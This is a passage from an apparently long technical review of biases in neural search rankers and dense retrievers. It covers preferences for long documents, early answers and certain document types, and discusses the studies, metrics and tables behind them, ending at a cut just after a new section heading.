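Language models can also favour long documents because of how researchers extract a score from them. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads Improve Attention-Based Re-Ranking*, studied rerankers that put 40 documents and a query into one prompt. Instead of asking the model to write an ordering, they read its attention weights. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every word piece, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far, which determines how much each earlier piece influences the current one. The score of a document is the weight that the query's word pieces give to it:

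$$s(d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{h} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a^{h}_{j,t}$$

Here *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to word piece *j* of the document when it processes word piece *t* of the query, and |*q*| is the number of word pieces in the query. The last sum runs over the whole document, so every extra word piece adds a little to the score. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.004 to each of the 50 word pieces in a short, relevant passage and 0.001 to each of the 500 in a long, irrelevant one. The totals are 0.20 and 0.50, so the irrelevant passage scores higher.

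Calibration corrects for this by running the prompt again with an empty query such as "N/A" and subtracting the result. If every word piece gets 0.0009 from the empty query, the short passage's total becomes 50 × 0.0031 = 0.155 and the long one's becomes 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, so the relevant passage now ranks higher.

Tran and colleagues measured the problem on over 4,000 cases from BEIR in which the right document was at most a fifth as long as the longest wrong one. The win rate is the share of these cases in which the right document scored higher than the longest wrong one.

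They tested three sets of attention heads: all of them, the eight "QR" heads that give the most attention to relevant documents, and their own choice, the eight "CoRe" heads that best separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. They chose both sets of eight using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For comparison, GPT-4 wrote out the usual listwise ordering.

| Heads | Model | Win rate | Win rate, calibrated | nDCG@10 | nDCG@10, calibrated |
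|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mistral 7B | 27% | 57% | 0.100 | 0.218 |
| All | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 59% | 0.108 | 0.250 |
| Eight QR heads | Mistral 7B | 50% | 68% | 0.229 | 0.255 |
| Eight QR heads | Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 68% | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Eight CoRe heads | Mistral 7B | 56% | 72% | 0.233 | 0.277 |
| Eight CoRe heads | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 69% | 0.269 | 0.290 |
| None (written ordering) | GPT-4 | 67% | – | 0.301 | – |

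The rerankers that used all heads without calibration did worse than random choice between the two documents. Calibration roughly doubled their win rates. Using only eight good heads, without calibration, helped almost as much, which suggests that many of the discarded heads were responding to length or to nothing useful.

Tran and colleagues take their calibrated results as direct evidence that their method isn't systematically biased towards long passages. The test only partly supports this, because it can detect a preference for long documents but not for short ones. The right document is always the shorter one, so a ranker that always chose the shorter text would win 100% of the time. The test also has no pairs of similar length, so it's unclear how many of the remaining losses, about 30%, are due to length and how many to difficult queries. GPT-4 had a lower win rate than the calibrated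 CoRe heads but a slightly higher nDCG@10, because the win rate is based on only one of the wrong documents.

Reading attention weights also requires access to a model's internals. The large correction for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.59, therefore applies to one way of using open models and provides little evidence about closed models that write out an ordering.

### One relevant sentence in a long document

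Suppose a document has 20 equal parts, one of which answers the query. Let that part's vector be (1, 0), the same as the query's, and let the other 19 be (0, 1). The average of the 20 vectors is (0.05, 0.95), and its cosine with the query is only 0.05. With one irrelevant part instead of 19, the cosine would be 0.71. The longer document scores much lower even though its answer is equally good.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, devised a way to measure this in real retrievers. They split the right document into chunks, encode each one separately and compare each with the query. The Evidence Dilution Index is

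$$\text{EDI} = \frac{m - s}{m - \bar{a}}$$

where *m* is the similarity of the best chunk, *ā* is the average over all chunks and *s* is the similarity of the whole document's vector. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If four chunks score 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and the document's vector scores 0.5, the index is 0.3/0.45, or 0.67. At 0 the document scores as well as its best chunk, and at 1 it does no better than an average chunk.

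The index can also be negative, because a combined vector can match the query better than any of its parts. For the query (1, 0), the chunks (1, 1) and (1, −2) score 0.71 and 0.45. Their average, (1, −0.5), scores 0.89 because the irrelevant components partly cancel, which gives an index of −1.44.

Their remedy, DICE, encodes a document in chunks of 1,024 word pieces and averages the chunk vectors, so the search system still stores one vector per document. Query processing stays the same, and the model needs no further training. Lyu and colleagues tested DICE on LongEmbed, a benchmark of long documents, with four language models converted into dense retrievers. Two of the benchmark's tasks, Passkey and Needle, hide one fact in unrelated text. The other four use real material, such as books and meeting transcripts. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after chunking. The Passkey and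 Needle columns give P@1 on texts of more than 4,000 word pieces, and the NarrativeQA column gives nDCG@10 on questions about stories.

| Model | Average over all tests | Passkey, long texts | Needle, long texts | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.6 → 50.6 | 3.3 → 35.3 | 7.3 → 25.3 | 18.1 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8 → 59.1 | 8.7 → 66.7 | 9.3 → 20.0 | 19.5 → 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.2 → 74.4 | 30.0 → 86.0 | 18.0 → 58.7 | 33.1 → 55.7 |
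| Dream 7B | 63.4 → 81.9 | 30.0 → 90.0 | 23.3 → 74.0 | 43.6 → 65.0 |

In one case, the query described a designer's complaints that a meeting room was unfriendly and the email slow. The correct transcript contained them in a few short phrases. That transcript ranked 128th with a single encoding and first with chunks. Among the real tasks, only Llama's score on meeting transcripts fell, from 29.2 to 27.6.

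Dilution by averaging can't fully explain these large gains, because DICE also averages. In a document of 32 chunks, the chunk with the answer still contributes only a thirty-second of the final vector. That can be enough to rank first when the competing documents contain no answer. Chunking changes the quality of the chunk vectors that go into the average. Chunks of 128 word pieces were too small and lowered Dream's average from 63.4 to 61.2. Keeping only the largest value in each position of the chunk vectors, instead of averaging, found every hidden key in the long Passkey texts but lowered NarrativeQA from 65.0 to 26.7.

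Some of the gain may come from truncation, where a model reads only the start of a long text. Dream and Mistral both scored exactly 30% on the long Passkey texts, after 100% and 99% on shorter ones. LongEmbed's long texts have about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 word pieces. A model that read only the first 4,096 would reach a randomly placed key in a half, a quarter and an eighth of them, respectively, or 29% on average. Lyu and colleagues argue that the context windows of modern retrievers are large enough for such texts. But these scores don't show whether the model diluted the answer or never read it.

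The index gives more direct evidence, though it is also mixed. Over 12,779 cases with Dream, DICE had the lower index in 92.8%, and the median fell from 0.055 to −0.709. The starting median of 0.055 means the single vector already scored nearly as high as the best chunk in a typical case. Dilution was a bigger problem with Mistral, where the median started at 0.404. With Dream, dilution was concentrated in the third of cases where relevance was most localised, and the median there fell from 0.35 to −0.16 after chunking. Part of the improvement is probably built into the measure, because it compares the document's vector with the same kind of chunks that DICE averages. The index also leaves out the scores of the wrong documents, which matter just as much for the ranking.

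Chunking triples or quadruples the compute needed to encode a document. A search engine encodes each document once, when it builds its index. The best chunk size varies between collections. On a news collection with shorter texts, chunks of 256 word pieces raised Dream's nDCG@5 from 36.7 to 39.0, but chunks of 512 lowered it to 35.4.

### What decides the direction

The scoring function seems to be the main factor in whether a ranker favours short or long documents. Two retrievers that differed only in their scoring function had opposite length preferences. In attention-based reranking, summing over word pieces favours long documents, though calibration removes most of this advantage. ColBERT's formula should also favour long documents, because it uses the best match for each query word and extra text can only add candidates, unless that text changes the vectors of the words already there.

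Model size seems to affect how strong the length preference is, but not in a consistent direction. Ni and colleagues' largest model returned longer documents than their smaller models on Touché-2020 and shorter ones on TREC-COVID. All the models used the same scoring function and training data.

The role of training data is less clear because none of these experiments varied it, but it probably has an effect. If marked passages are longer than the negatives on average, the gradient described earlier will raise the weight on length. Yu and colleagues also found that retrievers' preferences for answer position follow their training data. Data alone can't explain the results, though, because in ABNIRML the BERT and T5 cross-encoders had small length preferences in opposite directions on passages with matching word counts.

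A length preference caused by the similarity function isn't strictly a shortcut, because it can appear even when length doesn't predict relevance in the training data. It can still rank a document with only a title above a paper with an abstract. Correcting the training data might not remove it, since the two DistilBERT models differed despite identical training data.

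## Where in the document the answer appears

BM25 doesn't take into account where in a document the answer appears. If two documents contain the same words and a neural ranker gives a higher score to the one that opens with the answer, that preference can't come from BM25. Many older search engines gave extra weight to query words in a page's title, but engineers chose that weight, and it applied only to a labelled part of the page. A neural ranker may instead give extra weight to whatever text comes first.

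Search researchers also use "position" to mean a result's place on the results page. This affects rankers trained on click records, because people tend to click the top results regardless of their quality.

A listwise reranker can also respond to a document's position in the candidate list. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026) reports that passages near the end of the input are less likely to move to the top. It suggests two causes, the architecture of language models and an uneven placement of the relevant documents. Candidates usually arrive in first-stage order, so a model that favours early candidates will partly reproduce BM25's ranking even if it ignores word overlap. The effect may be smaller in practice than in controlled tests, at least for models that write answers from retrieved passages. *Do RAG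 Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that passage order had only a marginal effect on such models when real search systems supplied the passages. For over 60% of queries, the top ten included at least one highly distracting passage, and an unfavourable position reduced the influence of distracting and relevant passages alike.

### Measuring sensitivity to position

To test whether the answer's place inside a document matters, researchers sort queries into bins by where the answer appears in the right document and compute nDCG@10 for each bin. The Position Sensitivity Index, or PSI, turns the results into one number:

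$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)}$$

Here *s* is the set of bin scores. If a ranker scores 0.80 when the answer is at the beginning, 0.60 when it is in the middle and 0.50 when it is at the end, its PSI is 1 − 0.50/0.80, or 0.375. This means its worst score is 37.5% lower than its best. PSI uses only the best and worst scores, so it leaves out how the ranker performs at other positions.

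| Ranker | Beginning | Middle | End | Average | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, favours early answers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.375 |
| Good, favours late answers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.375 |
| Poor, favours early answers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| Poor everywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

PSI doesn't show which position a ranker favours. A ranker that does equally badly at every position gets a perfect 0, so readers also need the average score. Because PSI depends on only the best and worst bins, chance alone pushes it up when there are more bins with fewer queries in each, so values from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

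Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index and two benchmarks in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*. SQuAD-PosQ uses a question-answering dataset that records where each answer starts, and FineWeb-PosQ uses longer web passages. They tested BM25, dense retrievers, ColBERT-style models and cross-encoder rerankers. When the answer came later in the passage, the scores of the dense and ColBERT-style models fell by 15.6% on average, which would take an nDCG@10 of 0.80 down to about 0.68. BM25 and the rerankers were less affected.

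BM25 is a useful control because any change in its score between bins must come from the queries or the passages. Its score changes little, which suggests that late answers aren't much harder to find by their words. The preference for early text in ColBERT-style models is more surprising, because ColBERT's scoring formula takes the best match for each query word wherever it occurs. The preference must therefore be in the vectors that the network produces for each word piece.

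### Separating position from length

SQuAD-PosQ can't fully separate position from length. Its passages average 117 words, and an answer that starts 500 characters in can only occur in a passage longer than 500 characters. A dense retriever might do worse on such passages because of the dilution described above for long documents, rather than because it neglects late text.

*Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PosIR, which separates the effect of answer position from that of document length. It groups queries by the length of the relevant document, in steps of 512 tokens, and compares 20 answer positions within each group. PosIR has 310 datasets covering 31 subject areas in ten languages. A language model wrote the queries and marked the span of text that answers each one. Two rerankers and a language model checked that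 the document became less relevant when that span was removed.

The table gives PSI for five of the ten dense retrievers the researchers tested, and the average for all ten. The last column gives nDCG@10 for the shortest and the longest documents.

| Retriever | PSI, up to 512 word pieces | PSI, 513–1,024 | PSI, 1,025–1,536 | PSI, 1,537–2,048 | nDCG@10, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
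| gte-multilingual-base | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.613 → 0.320 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.629 → 0.433 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.727 → 0.539 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.758 → 0.523 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.705 → 0.163 |
| Average of ten | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.688 → 0.412 |

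The answer's position mattered little in short documents and much more in long ones. But a model can do worse on long documents without being sensitive to position. The nDCG@10 of llama-embed-nemotron-8b fell by almost a third between the shortest and longest documents, yet the model did about equally well wherever the answer appeared.

Most of the retrievers favoured early answers, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured late ones. The researchers took 3,131 English queries whose answers lay near the middle of the document and measured how strongly the score depended on each word piece. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sensitivity peaked at the very start of the document. For NV-Embed-v2, it was low over the first fifth and rose from the midpoint to the end. The researchers call this analysis correlational because they didn't change the text to see whether the ranking changed.

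They found no clear relation between PSI and a model's size, vector length, type of attention or way of combining word pieces into one vector. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less sensitive to position. On the longest documents, PSI fell from 0.49 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.44 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 8 billion. But NV-Embed-v2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b both produce vectors of 4,096 numbers and read text in both directions, yet one has the highest PSI in the table and the other nearly the lowest, which suggests that training is the more likely cause.

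Standard leaderboards are a poor guide to these failures. The ten models' ranking on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark, had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on PosIR's shortest documents but only 0.39 with their ranking on the longest. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the best MMTEB score, but its nDCG@10 on PosIR fell from 0.740 to 0.277.

PosIR's documents are at most 2,048 word pieces long, and its text outside English and Chinese is machine-translated. Its check on the answer span is also imperfect, because deleting a span can make a document less coherent as well as less relevant. The researchers reviewed 500 English examples by hand and judged the risk of accumulated errors to be minimal.

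### Answers beyond the first 512 word pieces

PosIR tested only dense retrievers. The 2025 results suggest rerankers are safe from this problem, but Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They tested over 20 models, almost all cross-encoders, on long documents. Each model's baseline, called FirstP, was the same model reading only the first 512 word pieces. On the standard collections, no long-document model beat its baseline by more than 5% on average.

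One explanation is that the long-document models can't use the extra text. Another is that the extra text rarely matters, because the answers are nearly always at the start. In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues checked this by tracing the marked MS MARCO passages back to their source documents. They matched about 85% of the passages. Of those, 85.9% started within the first 477 word pieces, although the documents average about 1,400. If answers were spread evenly, only about a third would start that early in a document of average length. In a second dataset, where people marked the relevant text by hand, the figure was 83.8%.

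The researchers then built MS MARCO FarRelevant, a collection that requires reading further. It joins MS MARCO passages into documents that each contain one relevant passage, which never starts before word piece 512. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (here on a scale from 0 to 1) for a selection of cross-encoders. The researchers first trained each one on ordinary MS MARCO documents and tested it, then trained it further on 50,000 queries from the new collection and tested it again.

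| Ranker | How it handles a long document | MS MARCO training only | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of the top 100 | – | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| First-stage retriever | – | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| FirstP (BERT) | Reads the first 512 word pieces | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP (BERT) | Scores each chunk, keeps the best score | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| PARADE Transformer | Combines chunk vectors with a small network | 0.243 | 0.419 |
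| Longformer | Reads the document whole, with limited attention | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC | Reads the document whole, with full attention | 0.120 | 0.397 |
| Neural Model 1 | Combines chunks with a word-matching network | 0.085 | 0.396 |

FirstP was bound to fail because its input never includes the answer. It did even worse than random order, probably because some of the wrong documents on the short list had text near the start that resembled the query. The failure comes from truncation, so it isn't evidence for or against a learned preference.

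The input to Longformer, MOSAIC and Neural Model 1 did include the answer. A Jina AI model that also processed whole documents scored only 0.069, close to random order. On the standard collections, these models had performed as well as their baselines or slightly better. Further training brought most such models to about 0.4, so their designs could handle late answers, but ordinary MS MARCO training hadn't prepared them to do so.

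MaxP lost far less because it scores each chunk as if it were a separate short text, so an answer 900 word pieces into the document is still at an ordinary position within its chunk. But MaxP gained little from further training, and the other long-document models overtook it.

The 2025 version adds RankGPT, a listwise prompting method, running on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also performed about as well as random ordering. Boytsov and colleagues suggest that such results come from overfitting to answers that appear early in documents. This explanation is less certain for RankGPT, because a prompt that includes only part of each long document would produce the same result.

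These findings seem to contradict the 2025 result that rerankers are robust to position. Much of the difference is probably due to the texts. A cross-encoder can read a SQuAD passage of 117 words in full, and the answer can't be far from where answers were in its training data. In FarRelevant, every answer is in a region where MS MARCO documents seldom have one. FineWeb-PosQ has longer passages, so length can't be the whole explanation, and the two studies also tested different rerankers with different training. Together, the results support the narrower claim that rerankers cope well with position in texts that they read in full and that are about as long as their training texts. An operator who gives a reranker whole web pages can't rely on that, and splitting the pages into chunks is safer unless there is training data with late answers.

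### How the preference develops

Even on short passages, a reranker can learn to favour early answers. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, trained three types of reranker on MS MARCO passages, in which answers also tend to come early. All three did substantially worse on a rebalanced test set, with answers spread evenly across the passage, than on the original one. The drop alone could mean that the rebalanced queries are harder, but the later experiments fit the researchers' interpretation that the models had learned to prioritise the beginning.

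The gradient account of shortcuts given earlier could explain this. If nearly all answers come early, a match near the end of a document rarely separates relevant documents from negatives, so training does little to make the network represent late text. The pressure to leave out late text is greater for a dense retriever, which must fit each document into a single vector.

Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, looked for the stage of training at which the preference appears. They started from T5, a Google language model, and extended it to read 2,048 word pieces. Training then had three stages:

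- Language-model training, in which the model fills in short missing spans in web documents.
- Contrastive pre-training, in which the model learns to give similar vectors to two random excerpts from the same document. This stage needs no queries or relevance labels.
- Fine-tuning on MS MARCO queries and their marked documents.

For 1,130 MS MARCO queries, Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced positions, from the start of its document to the end, and left the rest of the text unchanged. After fine-tuning had begun, the retriever did better than on the unedited documents when the passage came at the very beginning, and worse when it came anywhere else. A seven-billion-parameter retriever built on Llama 2 behaved the same way. More fine-tuning on MS MARCO, where the median relevant passage starts 746 characters into the document, strengthened the effect. Because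 the ten versions of each document contain nearly identical text, this experiment is better evidence of a position preference than a comparison of different queries. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* reached the same conclusion by moving single sentences.

Coelho and colleagues examined the earlier training stages by cutting documents into ten equal pieces and comparing each piece's vector with that of the whole document. All ten pieces were about equally similar to the whole after language-model training, but after contrastive pre-training the similarity fell steadily from the first piece to the last.

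Labels can't explain that change, because the excerpts came from random places, so every position was equally likely to be in a matching pair. Coelho and colleagues suggest the cause is how people write. Web pages often follow the inverted pyramid of news reporting, in which the opening summarises the rest. A summary resembles most other parts of the page, so representing the opening most strongly would help a model recognise excerpts from the same page.

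A moderate preference for early text may be partly justified, because the opening is often the best single guide to what a page is about. The preference becomes a shortcut when a retriever ranks a page that answers the query in its last paragraph below one that opens on the same subject but does not answer the query.

### Changing only the answer positions in training

Coelho and colleagues observed a bias that developed with ordinary training data, but they didn't vary where the answers appeared in that data. Yu and colleagues varied the position by cutting Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and having GPT-4o mini write queries that only one part answers. They trained dense retrievers on four mixes of these queries, with answers only at the beginning, only in the middle, only at the end, or evenly divided among the three. Every mix had about 41,000 examples and the same distribution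 of document lengths. Negatives came from the same length range as the right document, so the retrievers couldn't use length to identify it.

The researchers repeated this with eight base models, from BERT to Qwen3, in 32 training runs. The models differed in how they turn a text into one vector and in how they represent word order, and one did not represent word order explicitly. In every case, the retriever favoured the position emphasised in its training data. On SQuAD-PosQ, Qwen3-0.6B trained on early answers had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 when the answer started within the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it started after the first 500. When trained on late answers, the same model scored 0.415 and 0.702 respectively.

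The table gives results on SQuAD-PosQ for four of the eight models.

| Base model | PSI, early answers | PSI, middle answers | PSI, late answers | PSI, balanced | nDCG@10, best skewed mix | nDCG@10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 | 0.287 | 0.283 |
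| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 | 0.626 | 0.655 |

Balanced training produced the lowest PSI for every model. Yu and colleagues report reductions of 56% to 87% across their benchmarks, measured against the worst skewed mix for each model. Training on early answers is a more realistic baseline because MS MARCO has that skew, and against it the reduction on SQuAD-PosQ is 52% to 86%. Balanced training also gave the best mean nDCG@10 for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

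Two further tests make it harder to attribute the results to the base models' designs. Before retrieval training, Qwen3-0.6B's vector for a document depended mostly on the last third of the text. Removing that third changed the vector by 0.102, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. Training on examples with the answer early in the document reversed this tendency, and the changes were then 0.029 for the last third and 0.257 for the first.

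The other test prevented BERT from learning a position preference by removing its only source of word order, the position vectors it adds to its word pieces. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with these vectors fixed at zero. With the position vectors in place, training on early answers had made nDCG@10 fall by about 0.030 from each of the six position bins to the next, and training on late answers had made it rise by 0.048. Without them, both slopes were practically zero and nDCG@10 stayed between 0.39 and 0.47, so the retriever could still find answers. Engineers couldn't simply adopt this change, because a model without word order can't distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

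### What balanced training costs

Balanced training preserves quality on benchmarks whose answers are spread across the document, but results are less favourable on three BEIR collections. The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over all eight base models.

| Collection | Where the evidence tends to be | Trained on early answers | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Near the beginning | 0.491 | 0.357 |
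| HotpotQA | Near the beginning | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | More spread out | 0.351 | 0.393 |
| Average | | 0.393 | 0.345 |

A team that chose its retriever by average score would choose the one with the position preference. Boytsov and colleagues also found that answers usually appear early in six BEIR collections, which search researchers generally treat as collections of short documents. BEIR comes from different sources than MS MARCO but has the same skew, so good results on BEIR can't show that a retriever is free of the shortcut. If an operator's documents have this skew too, the preference will help. Balanced training is worthwhile mainly where answers can appear anywhere, as in contracts, manuals or meeting transcripts.

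The way the training queries were made limits the experiment. A language model wrote them all, and a query was kept only if three cross-encoder rerankers all scored the intended part of the article clearly above the other two. Only 16% of the 2.9 million candidates passed, and 70% of those were about the beginning of an article. The rerankers scored each part as a separate text, which should have kept their own position biases from affecting the selection. But the filter favours queries with one sharply localised answer, and many real questions need evidence from several places. In a separate check, a language model judged that, for 90.4% of the queries kept, only the intended part contained the answer.

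The models were also small, with 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and were trained without hard negatives such as BM25's mistakes. In Wikipedia, position is also hard to separate from content, because articles open with a summary. Yu and colleagues tested this by rearranging the parts and found that the preference followed the physical position, though they describe training positions as the dominant factor, but not the only one.

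Boytsov and colleagues had only limited success when they tried to remove the skew from training data for long-document rankers. This seems at odds with Yu and colleagues' results, but Yu and colleagues trained dense retrievers on queries written to fit each position, while Boytsov and colleagues worked mostly with cross-encoders and much longer inputs than those in SQuAD-PosQ. It is still an open question whether balanced data would do as much for a reranker that reads whole web pages.

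## Preferences for certain documents whatever the query

A ranker can favour a whole type of document, such as encyclopedia introductions, for every query. Search researchers call this a relevance prior, an estimate of P(*R* | *d*), the probability of relevance *R* given only the document *d*. A ranker's task is to estimate P(*R* | *q*, *d*), which also depends on the query *q*.

Older search engines had priors on purpose. In query likelihood, the word-counting formula that Câmara and Hauff compared with DistilBERT, Bayes' rule gives the prior a term of its own:

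$$\log P(d \mid q) = \log P(q \mid d) + \log P(d) + \text{constant}$$

Some ranking scores have two terms. The first measures how well the document's words match the query. Engineers choose the second, which doesn't depend on the query, and have based it on links from other pages, citations, readability and length. If it is based on links, a page with many incoming links has an advantage on every query, but the operator can read the term, change its weight or delete it. A link count is also evidence from outside the document, because other people made the links.

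Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, looked for unintended priors, which they suspected dense retrievers learn from the choice of which documents to label.

### How labels can teach a prior

People who build a search dataset label only a small share of its documents, and their methods favour some types of document. The claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, came from highly visited Wikipedia articles. The questions in MIRACL, another Wikipedia dataset, came from the first 100 words of articles, so the passages marked as answers are mostly opening paragraphs.

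The contrastive loss described earlier turns such a skew into a preference. Let *p*(*d* | *q*) be the probability that *d* is the marked answer to *q*, *p*(*d*) the same probability averaged over all queries, and *n*(*d*) the probability that training draws *d* as a negative. If the choice of negatives doesn't depend on the query, the score that minimises the loss is, up to a constant for each query,

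$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p(d \mid q)}{n(d)} = \log\frac{p(d \mid q)}{p(d)} + \log\frac{p(d)}{n(d)}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the query, so it is a prior over documents. If opening paragraphs make up 60% of marked answers and 10% of negatives, and documents are otherwise alike, the term adds log 6, or 1.79, to the score of every opening paragraph and subtracts 0.81 from the score of every other passage. When two passages match a query equally well, the opening paragraph therefore scores 2.6 higher. If the negatives are instead the marked answers to other queries, *n*(*d*) equals *p*(*d*) and the term is zero.

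Valentini and colleagues checked that real training behaves this way by adding an artificial prior to the training data. They took 1,000 queries with marked answers from LoTTE, a collection of Stack Exchange posts, and about 200,000 unjudged posts of similar length on the same topics. They put the meaningless tag "[X]" at the start of 90% of the marked answers and 10% of the other posts. In the test set, half of the relevant posts had the tag.

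Two small retrievers trained on these data ranked relevant posts lower when the tag was missing. The effect was stronger when every marked answer had the tag in training, and there was no effect when half did. BM25 showed no difference. Because the tag has no meaning and the researchers controlled where it went, this is good causal evidence that labels can create a prior. The experiment can't show how strong the priors in ordinary training data are.

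### Finding the prior in document vectors

For that, Valentini and colleagues turned to three high-performing retrievers, bge-en-icl (BGE for short), NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct (GTE). They left BGE's document vectors unchanged and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell marked documents from negatives. It computes

$$\hat{P}(R \mid d) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d} + b)$$

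where **d** is the document's vector, **w** and *b* are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier never sees a query. Its training examples were BGE's own, which are public and include about 2.3 million marked documents and 13 million negatives.

The researchers then tested it on unseen documents. AUC, the measure in the table, is the chance that a random relevant document gets a higher prior than a random unjudged one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

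| Dataset | Documents | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Wikipedia | 0.926–0.940 |
| Climate-FEVER | Wikipedia | 0.886–0.911 |
| MIRACL | Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.834–0.845 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia passages | 0.753–0.772 |
| DBpedia | Entries on people, places and things | 0.636–0.655 |
| MS MARCO | Web text | 0.590–0.648 |
| FiQA | Answers about finance | 0.536–0.603 |
| LoTTE | Stack Exchange answers | 0.546–0.550 |
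| SciFact | Scientific abstracts | 0.450–0.545 |
| NFCorpus | Medical and nutrition texts | 0.426–0.500 |

On FEVER, the classifier can usually identify the relevant document without the claim, but on SciFact and NFCorpus it does no better than chance.

Some of this signal was there before retrieval training. The researchers ran the same test on Mistral 7B, the language model BGE was built from. BGE's vectors gave a higher AUC on eight of the ten datasets, and the difference was clear on five. The gaps were largest on the four Wikipedia datasets. Training strengthened the signal, but BGE was also trained on tasks other than retrieval, so relevance labels may not explain the whole increase. As always with this method, known as probing, the classifier can also find information in a vector that the retriever barely uses.

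Valentini and colleagues next trained one classifier for each of the three retrievers and compared their priors on 10,000 documents per collection. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.54 on LoTTE and 0.55 to 0.69 on MIRACL. They conclude that the retrievers encode similar priors independently. I think the evidence for independence is weaker than they suggest, because all three classifiers learned from the same million labelled documents, so any vectors that describe a document's style and topic well would produce some agreement.

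### Whether a low prior makes a document harder to find

A better test is whether the prior predicts rankings. Valentini and colleagues measured a document's findability, which is the average of 1/rank over all the queries it answers, with 0 for ranks beyond 100. A page that answers two queries, ranking first for one and fourth for the other, has a findability of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

For all three dense retrievers, relevant documents with a higher prior were easier to find on most datasets. The trend was strong on six datasets, including MS MARCO and FEVER, and weak on five others. It was weak on Climate-FEVER even though the AUC there was about 0.9, so a prior that is easy to detect may have little effect. BM25 had no consistent trend. Findability rose with the prior on DBpedia and LoTTE, fell on MIRACL and Climate-FEVER, and was flat on MS MARCO.

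High-prior documents might be easier to find for other reasons, such as being longer, which they are on most of the datasets. The researchers therefore took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of priors and paired each with the paragraph from the bottom tenth that was most similar on ten features, including length, density of names and numbers, word rarity and position in the article. One pair was the opening paragraphs of the articles on Britain's National Railway Museum and a historic commercial building in New Providence, Iowa, which have 106 and 104 content words.

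GPT-4.1 mini wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily, while BM25's gap was considerably smaller. This is the strongest evidence from real retrievers, but the queries are a weakness. One query for the Iowa building asks how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, which many other pages could answer better. BM25's smaller gap on the same queries suggests that they don't explain the whole difference for the dense retrievers. Valentini and colleagues call the result an association, not a demonstrated cause.

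To describe what the retrievers favour, the researchers gave 500 pairs of high-prior and low-prior documents to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked how the two groups differed. A second language model then sorted 250 new documents into the two groups using only that description, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Collection | High prior | Low prior | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
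| MIRACL | Comprehensive, explanatory paragraphs | Short fragments and isolated facts | 78% |
| LoTTE | Answers that build conceptual understanding | Step-by-step guides to specific tasks | 74% |
| MS MARCO | Clean, objective educational text | Badly formatted or commercial pages | 69% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific abstracts) | Health research with structured abstracts | Technical, mathematical fields | 59% |

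The first row resembles the labelling pattern in MIRACL, where unjudged paragraphs tend to come from the middle or end of an article and contain pronouns that refer to something outside the paragraph.

### Machine-written text

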